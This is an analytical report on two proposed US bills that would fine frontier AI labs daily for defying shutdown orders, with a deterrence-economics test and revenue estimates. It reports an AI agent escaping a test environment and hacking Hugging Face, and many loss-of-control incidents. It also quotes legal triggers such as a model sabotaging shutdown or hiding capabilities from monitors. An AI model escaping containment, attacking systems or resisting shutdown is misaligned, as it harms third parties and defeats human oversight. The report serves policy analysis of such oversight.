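# Whether daily fines can make frontier AI labs obey shutdown orders

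## Shutdown orders and the daily penalties proposed for defying them

A shutdown order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. No U.S. federal law provides for one by name. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would change that. Both would enforce the order with a daily penalty, a civil fine that the government can charge for each day a violation continues. The fine would be up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act and up to $10 million under the FRONTIER Act, though regulators seldom charge the statutory maximum.

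The orders would apply to frontier labs, the companies that train and run the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to their models through apps and through programming interfaces that other businesses build on, and their own staff use the models too. If the daily fine for defying a shutdown order is less than what a lab earns or saves each day by keeping the model running, a lab that cares only about money will pay the fine and keep running it.

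### What switching off a model involves

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. To use it, a lab loads the weights onto specialized chips in data centers, which run a computation called inference for every request. Switching off a model can mean several things. The lab can close user accounts and the programming interface while the model keeps running for its own staff. It can stop inference for everyone. It can bar its own engineers and automated systems from using the model, or halt the training that would improve it or produce its successor. If an order requires only some of these steps, the lab can lawfully skip the rest. For example, a model that customers can't reach may still be writing code inside the company, and if the danger comes from that work, cutting off customers does little to reduce it.

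Shutting down a model does not destroy its weights, and the Kill Switch Act would require a lab to preserve them. A lab that has obeyed can usually restart the model whenever it likes, so a daily penalty suits an order that the lab must keep obeying every day. However, once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

A civil penalty is money that a company owes the government for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. A criminal fine is a punishment that follows conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and individuals convicted of the same crime may go to prison. Neither compensates victims, who receive damages instead. An injunction is a court's order to do something or to stop doing it. Disobeying it is contempt, which the court can punish itself, including with fines. An agency cannot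 punish disobedience of its orders as contempt, so a bill that creates such an order has to specify what happens to a company that ignores it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would amend the Homeland Security Act. It would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a model down. It would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power to order a company to act once a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

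The Kill Switch Act covers a broad range of incidents. An incident counts if a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability or an action from a monitoring system, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts, and is defined even more broadly as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, whether or not harm results. However, the Secretary must first determine that an incident has happened, and cannot act on a forecast. The order must also be proportionate to the incident, so a small lapse would not justify a full shutdown.

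The bill covers a company if its system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and if the company offers such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. For a company that earned just $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine is nearly 15 times the daily revenue from the technology. Because the maximum is a fixed sum, that ratio shrinks as a lab's revenue from the technology grows.

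It is unclear whether a shutdown order could cover unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those a company offers to third parties, but the bill defines the technology only by computing cost. A lab that qualifies because it sells one model might therefore have to switch off another it has never sold. The bill also leaves a gap around training, because the actions it lists all concern running a model or giving access to it. However, the Secretary's order "may include" those actions, so a government lawyer could argue that the list is not complete.

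These gaps matter because they may exclude the incident that surrounded the bill's introduction. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) quotes Lieu presenting the bill as an answer to a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". Yet the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberate attack on a system to find its flaws), and, as Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside such a test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the poor fit. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment,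 and that an agent inside another company's servers has left that environment. A court would have to settle whether the words "other structured testing" would still protect the lab.

Homeland Security could charge a company up to $2 million a day for most breaches, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability or to report an incident within 15 days. It could charge up to $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency section, which include defying a shutdown order and neglecting the duties that come with it: preserving the weights and operating records, notifying users, and confirming to the department that the company has complied. In both cases, the department would set the amount after a hearing, weighing factors that include the company's culpability and good faith.

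A clause near the end of the bill exempts violations that are trivial or result from a technical defect, provided the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. A lab that shut down most of its servers and blamed a fault for the rest might try to claim this exemption. At $20 million a day, 30 days of fines would total $600 million.

### The FRONTIER Act

The second bill, H.R. 9925, is much larger. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Most of the bill covers transparency reports, outside audits and licensing for independent evaluators. Breaches of those duties carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's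 *Section-by-Section Summary*. The shutdown power is in Section 8.

Under Section 8 the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Because "imminent" means present or impending, Commerce could act before anything had gone wrong, which Homeland Security could not do under the other bill, but it would need evidence of a far larger danger.

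The Hugging Face breach shows how much the two triggers differ. It was a cyberattack by agents acting on their own, so it fits the FRONTIER Act's description of the conduct, and the Act has no exception for testing. But the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so Commerce would have had to find that continued use of the model threatened something far worse. Neither bill, as introduced, clearly covers the best-known loss of control so far.

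The FRONTIER Act is broader in scope. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. An order may cover all or part of a model's development, deployment and internal use. By default it extends to modified versions of the model and to later models that the developer trains largely on its outputs, so a lab could not escape the order by relabeling a slightly altered copy. The order also binds affiliates, successors and anyone else who knows of it and acts in concert with the developer.

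The order comes in two stages. Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without prior notice if the danger is too close to allow it. That order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the lab shut down longer, Commerce must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding each time. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision falls on day 40, and Commerce has five days left to issue the final order. If it misses that deadline, it cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

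This timetable also limits the fine, since a lab cannot violate an order that has lapsed. A lab that defied a provisional order for its full 45 days would face at most $450 million for a single continuing violation. If it then defied one final order, the maximum for the combined 135 days would be $1.35 billion. The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for its orders, and its maximum fine for 135 days would be $2.7 billion. The comparison is rough because the FRONTIER Act's cap applies "per violation", and a lab that both served customers and continued training might commit two violations on the same day. Under the FRONTIER Act, willful defiance would also be a crime, with up to 10 years in prison for individuals, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

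| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk, present or impending |
| Scope | Inference, user access, full shutdown; internal models uncertain; training not listed | Development, deployment and internal use, including modified and derived models |
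| Duration | No time limit | Provisional order up to 45 days; final orders of 90 days, renewable |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, answer within five days; petition to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days | Agency hearing on a provisional order; federal district court in Washington once the order is final, then appeal |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

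Under either bill, a lab that thinks the order is mistaken must obey first and argue afterward. A petition to Homeland Security does not suspend the order, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The FRONTIER Act is stricter. Except on constitutional claims, courts may not review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, and suing over the final order does not pause it. For up to 45 days, a lab with a strong non-constitutional objection could raise it only at an agency hearing. The daily penalty would matter most during those weeks, when a lab would be most tempted to defy the order.

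The two bills could also conflict. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security could probably still act on a past incident that posed no wider danger. But an order based on fear of a catastrophe would be unenforceable, and a fine for ignoring it would be hard to defend. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence to the Kill Switch Act that expressly refers to Section 8.

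### Measures without a shutdown order

Other proposals would enforce AI rules through financial penalties or the courts without giving an official the power to switch a model off. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, so a lab that refused would have to withdraw its model from the market. This comes close to a shutdown order, except that the lab could keep training the model and using it internally.

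Unlike the fines in the House bills, the fine in this bill has a minimum of "not less than $1,000,000 per day" and no maximum. In principle, a court could fine a very large lab far more than $20 million a day. But with no maximum and no list of factors to consider, a judge would have little guidance, and the lab would have grounds to challenge any large sum as arbitrary. The bill also doesn't specify whether the fine is civil or criminal, or who would bring the case.

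California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and already in force, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law contains no power to order a shutdown, and its penalty has no daily rate, so delay alone does not increase a lab's fine. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would go further, and its preemption clause would override parts of SB 53. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53 among the state laws the clause targets.

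Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court and proving a foreseeable and imminent risk, with thresholds of harm much like those in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called himself "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

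The critics are right about speed, because a judge needs time to hear evidence about a model's abilities, and the model may run in the meantime. But they overlook an advantage the draft has in securing obedience. Once the court had ruled, a lab that kept its model running would be defying a judge and could be held in contempt, whereas under the House bills it would at first be defying only an agency. Until the court ruled, however, the lab would have no order to defy.

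### What a court could order under existing law

Without any of these bills, a government that wants a lab to stop must persuade a court that the lab is breaking a more general law. California is trying this now. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach. The complaint calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

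The suit is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

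Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. Such an injunction could forbid a kind of testing, or keep a model offline until certain safeguards exist. Press accounts describe a demand for changed practices, and none mentions a request to switch off a particular model. This route is also slow, since Bonta filed nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach and the state still has to win the case.

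The penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. It would take 8,000 of them to equal one day's maximum under the Kill Switch Act. California has also asked that OpenAI surrender any profits it made from the alleged violations, a remedy that neither House bill contains. The amount surrendered would rise with those profits, whereas a fixed daily maximum stays the same however large the lab.

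### Status in December 2026

None of the federal proposals has become law. The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. The Senate sent the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. Anthropic's text is still a draft.

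The FRONTIER Act is still being revised. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models under test, in response to the Hugging Face breach. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that no bill text had followed, so the proposed penalty is still July's $10 million a day, though negotiators may change it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire and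 have to be reintroduced.

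## The condition a daily penalty must meet to deter

Whatever maximum fine Congress sets, a lab that receives a shutdown order can weigh the fine against what it gains by keeping the model running. Economists usually analyze that choice with a theory from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offense if he expects to do better by it than by spending his time and resources on anything else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people, and only their costs and benefits differ.

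### A test for each day

Suppose an offense brings in an income of Y, and the offender has a probability p of having to pay a fine f. On average he keeps

p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf

An offender who cares only about his average income will commit an offense whenever Y − pf is more than he could earn lawfully, where Y is his income from the offense, p is the probability that he is fined, and f is the fine. For a lab under a shutdown order, let G be what it earns by defying the order for one more day, minus what it would earn that day by obeying. Another day of defiance therefore pays, on average, whenever G is greater than p times the daily fine, F.

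The lab would also pay late, after hearings and appeals. Money due in two years costs less than money due today, because the lab can invest it in the meantime. Becker discounted the future earnings that a prisoner loses, and a late fine needs the same treatment. If the lab earns 12 percent a year on its money and pays after two years, each dollar of fine costs it 1/1.12², or about 80 cents. Calling that fraction d, the fine deters if

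p × d × F > G

The left side is the expected penalty. F is the sum that the regulator actually charges, which may be well below the statutory maximum.

A hypothetical lab gains $6 million a day by defying an order. It has a 50 percent chance of having to pay the fine, and would pay two years later, which reduces the fine's present value to 80 percent of its face value. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $4 million. The lab comes out $2 million ahead each day, even though the fine is two-thirds larger than its gain. At the Kill Switch Act's $20 million, the expected penalty is $8 million and the lab should obey. The break-even fine is $6 million divided by 0.4, or $15 million. The government could also improve collection instead of raising the fine. If the chance of payment rose to 80 percent, $10 million a day would be enough.

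If a lab cares only about how much it expects to pay on average, doubling the chance of payment deters it as much as doubling the fine. Becker showed that an offender who dislikes risk responds more to an increase in the fine than to a proportional increase in its likelihood, and that the reverse is true of an offender who likes risk. He noted that people with experience of the courts tend to think likelihood matters more, which on his theory would mean that offenders like risk. Founders who have staked a company on an uncertain technology may like risk too. If so, a huge fine that they will probably escape deters them less than the average payment suggests.

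Regulators' mistakes also weaken the fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in their economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, explain that fining the innocent reduces deterrence just as clearing the guilty does, because both narrow the gap between what violators and law-abiding firms expect to pay. If a regulator wrongly clears a share εA of the violators it pursues and wrongly fines a share εC of the innocent firms it pursues, the fine deters only as much as an error-free fine (1 − εA − εC) times as large. Suppose that Homeland Security pursued defiant and obedient labs equally often, wrongly cleared 15 percent of the defiant ones, and wrongly fined 15 percent of the obedient ones because it misjudged what counts as a complete shutdown. The expected penalty of $8 million would then deter no better than one of $5.6 million, and the invented lab would go back to defying the order.

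### Pricing the harm or forbidding the act

The right size for the fine depends on the government's goal. If it wants violators to pay for the harm they do, Polinsky and Shavell show that the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of payment, or h/p. The expected fine then equals the harm, so a violator goes ahead only if he gains more than others lose. If running the model did $3 million of harm a day and the lab had a 50 percent chance of paying, the right fine, ignoring delay, would be $6 million a day. A lab with $6 million a day to gain would pay $3 million a day on average and keep the model running, which is the right outcome under this goal because the lab's gain exceeds the harm.

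Alternatively, the government may want the violation to stop, no matter how much anyone gains from it. Becker wrote that if deterrence were the only aim, the government could reduce offenses almost at will by raising the chance of conviction close to 1 and setting the punishment above the gain. That punishment doesn't depend on the size of the harm. Becker thought both rules were too simple because they ignore the cost of catching and punishing offenders. That objection matters less here because there are few frontier labs to watch.

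The legal scholar Robert Cooter gave the two approaches their names. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), a price is money charged for doing what is permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing what is forbidden. According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of that article published in the American Enterprise Institute's magazine *Regulation*, a small change in a price changes what many people do, because someone who wants a little more of the good pays a little more. With a sanction, the penalty jumps as soon as a person breaks the law. The jump is usually more than enough to deter, so small changes in the penalty's size or likelihood have little effect.

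Cooter advises officials to set a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity there should be, and to impose a sanction if they know how much there should be but can't measure the harm. A shutdown order closely fits the second case. Once an official issues one, the permitted amount of the activity is zero, while the harm from one more day is a small and unknown chance of a disaster. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage is $1 billion. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing that much damage on a given day, the expected harm would be $10 million, and if the chance were 0.1 percent, it would be $1 million. Officials couldn't set the price because nobody could say with confidence which figure was right.

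Quick and independent review is a better remedy for mistaken shutdown orders than a fine low enough for a lab to ignore, although the FRONTIER Act would delay most review by a court. Someone who distrusts the government's judgment might prefer the low fine because it works as a price. If Homeland Security shut down a harmless model that hospitals relied on, the lab could pay and keep running it, whereas an effective sanction would make it stop. But the same fine would let the lab ignore a correct order, and a lab that profits from a model is badly placed to judge the danger to everyone else.

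The House bills combine features of a sanction and a price. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department would weigh a company's culpability and good faith, and according to Cooter, a penalty that depends on the offender's state of mind is usually a sanction. But a flat daily rate works like a price, because each extra day costs the same amount. If the expected penalty is below G, the fine is in effect a fee for using a forbidden model.

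It would be risky to set the fine only just above the lab's estimated gain from disobeying, because regulators may underestimate that gain. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell 1993) gives the example of an act that brings in $1,000. If a court estimates the gain at $950 and fines the violator that amount, he still keeps $50, so he will go ahead whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. Polinsky and Shavell also calculated the effect on a million hypothetical people whose gains and harms each ranged evenly from $1 to $100. When the authorities misjudged both by at most $1, penalties based on gain left total welfare 32 percent below its best possible level, while penalties based on harm left it less than 1 percent below. Even when errors in measuring harm reached $25, harm-based penalties left it only 4 percent below. They conclude that penalties should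 generally be based on harm.

Regulators could hardly follow that advice for a shutdown order because they would know so little about the harm, but the reasoning still applies. When an act ought to stop, overestimating the gain does no damage, while underestimating it can make the fine too small to deter. Suppose officials judged the invented lab's gain to be $5 million a day, but it was really $6 million. Their break-even fine would be $12.5 million, and they might charge $13 million to be safe. The expected penalty would be $5.2 million, which is less than the real gain, so the lab would keep the model running. A fine meant to compel obedience therefore needs a wide margin over the best estimate of G.

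### Fines the lab already owes

After 30 days at $10 million a day, the invented lab owes $300 million. This debt gives a lab that follows the test no further reason to obey, because it owes the money whether or not it stops today. Disobeying for another day still brings a gain of $6 million against an expected penalty of $4 million. If nothing else changes, a daily fine that is too low at the start will remain too low however long it runs.

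The debt can matter indirectly. A large one may make the government more determined to collect, which raises p, or make a court more willing to reduce the bill, which lowers the amount the lab expects to pay. A rate that rose with each week of defiance would also change the calculation, because later days would cost the lab more than earlier ones. The House bills set only a flat maximum, so a regulator could create such a schedule by starting below that maximum and raising the fine each week, but the fine would then be weaker in the first weeks.

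### Canceling the debt when the lab complies

Lawbreakers often settle with the authorities before trial, and a lab may expect the government to forgive its accrued fines once it complies. That expectation can make the fine a weaker or stronger deterrent, depending on when the lab starts to expect forgiveness.

The prospect of having fines cancelled on compliance encourages defiance before any debt has built up. A fine of $20 million a day should make the hypothetical lab obey at once. But if the lab is confident that the government will cancel all its fines once it complies, it can defy the order for 30 days, keep $180 million in gains, and then stop without paying a fine. The Kill Switch Act's exemption for technical defects corrected within 30 days would have much the same effect for any lab that could claim it.

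Once a lab owes fines, an offer to cancel them gives it a new reason to comply. Suppose the fine is only $10 million a day, and after 30 days the government unexpectedly offers to cancel the $300 million debt if the lab complies that day. After accounting for the chance that the lab never pays and the delay if it does, the debt costs the lab $120 million. If the lab refuses the offer, it needs 60 more days of defiance, at a net gain of $2 million a day, to make up that amount. A surprise waiver can therefore get a lab to comply when the fine alone is too low, but a waiver the lab expects can stop an otherwise sufficient fine from deterring it. The offer also needs a deadline, because otherwise the lab can gain another $6 million by waiting a day to accept.

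Canceling the whole debt may also be more generous than necessary. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a government can persuade violators to report themselves by charging slightly less than the fine they would otherwise expect, which barely reduces deterrence. A defiant lab would need a larger discount, because stopping means giving up future gains. On day 30 of a 45-day provisional order, the invented lab could expect to clear another $30 million by holding out, so it would stop if it could settle its $120 million expected cost for less than $90 million. But other labs would hear of the settlement and expect similar terms. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the state may be able to offset the effect of settlements by raising the penalty, but a regulator that already charges the statutory maximum cannot do that.

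### When the lab can pay no more

A fine can take no more than the lab has. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly as it would a $30,000 one. He was writing about accidents, such as one at a nuclear plant. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose no more than $100 million. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay a further penalty and so has no reason to fear one.

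A daily fine can grow beyond what the government can collect from a company simply by accumulating. Suppose the government could collect at most $600 million from the hypothetical lab. At $20 million a day, the lab would owe that much by day 30, and further defiance would not increase what it pays.

This also affects the lab's decision on the first day if the order is likely to last. The lab's expected payment can't exceed 0.5 × 0.8 × $600 million, or $240 million, however long it holds out. At $6 million a day, its total gain passes that amount after 40 days. A lab that spent the money as it came in, or moved it where the government couldn't recover it, would profit from defying an order that lasted longer, even though the fine passes the daily test. Polinsky and Shavell mention transfers to related companies and offshore accounts as ways of hiding assets. Doubling the fine to $40 million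 a day would not help much with a long order, because the lab would reach its limit on day 15 and its maximum expected payment would still be $240 million.

Economists have often treated a party's inability to pay and its chance of escaping detection as the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating the two. The distinction matters for a daily penalty because a higher fine can make up for a low chance of being caught, but not for a company's inability to pay.

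How soon a real lab would reach its limit depends on its size and debts. A company that barely met the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days at the maximum rate. For a lab with many times that revenue, the limit is far off, and the daily comparison with G matters more.

A law can also require firms to hold minimum assets or liability insurance before they start a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep out some firms that have few assets but should be allowed to take part. Insurance would work especially badly for a shutdown order, because a lab whose insurer paid the fines would have no financial reason to obey.

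### What the test assumes about the lab

The inequality treats a lab as a single decision-maker. In practice the company pays the fine while its executives decide whether to obey, and an executive whose bonus depends on a product launch may gain from a choice that costs the shareholders money. Polinsky and Shavell write that, in theory, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will use contracts and monitoring to control its staff. But a contract can threaten an employee only with the loss of money, and the harm he could cause may far exceed what he has. Polinsky and Shavell therefore see a case for threatening individuals with jail, as the FRONTIER Act does for willful defiance. Disagreement inside a lab could also help the government, for instance if engineers refused to run a model that had been ordered shut down.

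The test also depends on what the lab believes. Polinsky and Shavell stress that people respond to the chance and size of a penalty as they perceive them. If the invented lab's real chance of paying were 90 percent, a fine of $10 million would cost it $7.2 million a day on average, and it ought to obey. If it believed the chance was 50 percent, it would defy the order and discover its mistake only when the fine fell due, perhaps two years later, when it would be too late to prevent any harm. Such an error is especially likely under a new law, because a lab has no past cases to learn from. The lab would also be uncertain about F, because the regulator has discretion over the amount.

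Finally, a lab may want things other than money. Becker's theory can account for this, because he defined the income from an offense as "monetary plus psychic" and counted every punishment at its monetary equivalent. A lab that fears public disgrace faces a larger penalty than the fine alone, and may obey even when the fine is too small to deter it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that guilt and disapproval restrain people, but caution that the private gains from misconduct are often large enough to outweigh both.

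Nance (1997), in *Guidance Rules and Enforcement Rules*, goes further and blames the "bad man" view of law for distorting economic analysis. The phrase comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who imagined a person who cares only about the consequences the law might have for him. Nance would use that figure only in settings where it has proved relevant. Many companies obey orders simply because they are orders, and for them the inequality is stricter than necessary.

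For other labs it may be too lenient. If a lab's leaders believed that stopping for 45 days would give a decisive lead to a rival they distrusted, they might value those days far above the revenue at stake. A regulator who calculated G from the company's accounts would then set the fine too low.

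## Estimating what a lab gains from each day of defiance

To apply the deterrence test, a regulator needs a value for G, the lab's gain from one more day of defiance. Labs do not publish this number, but outsiders can now make a rough estimate from the finances Anthropic had to disclose before it went public in November 2026.

### Revenue per day

Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the three months to September 30, 2026, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That is an average of $184 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million is 5.4 percent of that daily revenue, and the Kill Switch Act's $20 million is 10.9 percent.

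Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports a later, higher figure. The company's run rate, an estimate of yearly revenue at the current pace, reached about $81 billion on October 31, or $222 million a day. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can inflate it. The company also warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply. The quarterly figure is safer because it counts sales already made.

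Any such figure goes out of date quickly. In the same quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in $1,382 million, or $15 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would have exceeded its revenue. The same fine would have been 16 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, just before Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act, and 11 percent one quarter later.

OpenAI is smaller on this measure. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, or $109 million a day (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The two maximum fines would be 9 and 18 percent of that daily revenue. OpenAI also told investors that it ended September with an annual run rate of roughly $50 billion, or $137 million a day. These figures come from people familiar with the investor briefing, so they are less reliable than Anthropic's filed accounts. The two labs also count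 revenue differently, since Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

### Why the gain is neither revenue nor profit

A lab's revenue overstates what it gains from defiance if the order covers only one model. A FRONTIER Act order, for example, would not cover earlier models by default, so a lab could obey by moving its customers to an older model and keep whatever they still paid. But if the lab had used the dangerous model to train later ones, the order might cover those too, and the lab could lose most of its newest products at once.

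Customers' willingness to accept the older model depends on what rivals offer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts cut Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Dina reports that OpenAI has also been cutting prices aggressively. In a market like that, a customer who loses access to Anthropic's best model may prefer OpenAI's best to Anthropic's second best.

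A shutdown would only delay some sales. A company that uses the model to check old code can wait a week and then run the whole job. The lab also keeps what subscribers have already paid for the month, unless it gives refunds. But this gives Anthropic fairly little protection, because about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, as Kahn notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

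Serving customers also costs money, and a lab saves some of it when it stops. But the lab's profit understates what it gains by continuing, because most of its expenses would remain after a shutdown. Lorica points out in *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) that Anthropic's operating results include the cost of training new models as well as the cost of serving customers. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about $6 million a day, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, or $118 million a day. A lab with an operating loss would usually lose even more if it switched its model off.

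The estimate therefore needs four numbers:

G = R × s × (1 − k) × m

R is the lab's daily revenue, s is the share that comes from the models under the order, k is the share of that revenue the lab keeps by moving customers to other models, and m is the margin, the part of each lost dollar of sales that the lab doesn't recover through lower costs.

### Three cases for a worked lab

The example lab has revenue of $184 million a day. Its finances come from Anthropic's accounts, which are not evidence of whether Anthropic would defy an order.

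In the low case, the order covers a model that brings in 25 percent of revenue, or $46 million a day. If the lab obeys, customers move three-quarters of that spending to its older models, and the lab loses $11.5 million a day in sales. With a margin of 50 percent, it therefore gains about $6 million from each day of defiance.

In the middle case, the model brings in half of the lab's revenue, customers move only half of that spending elsewhere, and the margin is 60 percent. The lab would lose $46 million in sales a day by obeying, so it gains about $28 million a day by defying the order.

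In the high case, the order covers every model the lab has. No older model is available and none of the lab's costs stop, so the lab gains the full $184 million from each day of defiance.

The shares s and k are guesses. Published breakdowns of Anthropic's revenue separate usage fees from subscriptions but don't show revenue by model. The lab would know the figures, and a regulator would have to get them from its records, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it estimates what polluters saved.

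A filed figure can be used for the margin instead. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers (its cost of revenue) in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, which is a margin of about 85 percent. Using this margin raises the low case to $10 million a day and the middle case to $39 million.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from the models under the order | 25% | 50% | 100% |
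| Share of that revenue kept through older models | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Assumed margin on lost sales | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Gain per day of defiance | $6 million | $28 million | $184 million |
| Gain with the filed margin of 85% | $10 million | $39 million | $157 million |
| $10 million fine as a share of the gain (assumed margin) | 174% | 36% | 5% |
| $20 million fine as a share of the gain (assumed margin) | 348% | 72% | 11% |

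The 85 percent figure seems too high for this purpose. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, or $54 million a day, on computing power under short-term commitments, which Rijo quotes it as saying "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts. If the lab switched off one model, it could move other work onto the freed chips and let some of the expensive rentals lapse, which would save more than the average cost of serving a customer. Partners that resell the model presumably also keep a share of each sale. If Anthropic records that share outside its cost of revenue, a lost sale would save the company more than the filed margin implies. The $6 million and $28 million figures are therefore useful as cautious estimates, because a fine too small to outweigh them would also fail against the larger ones.

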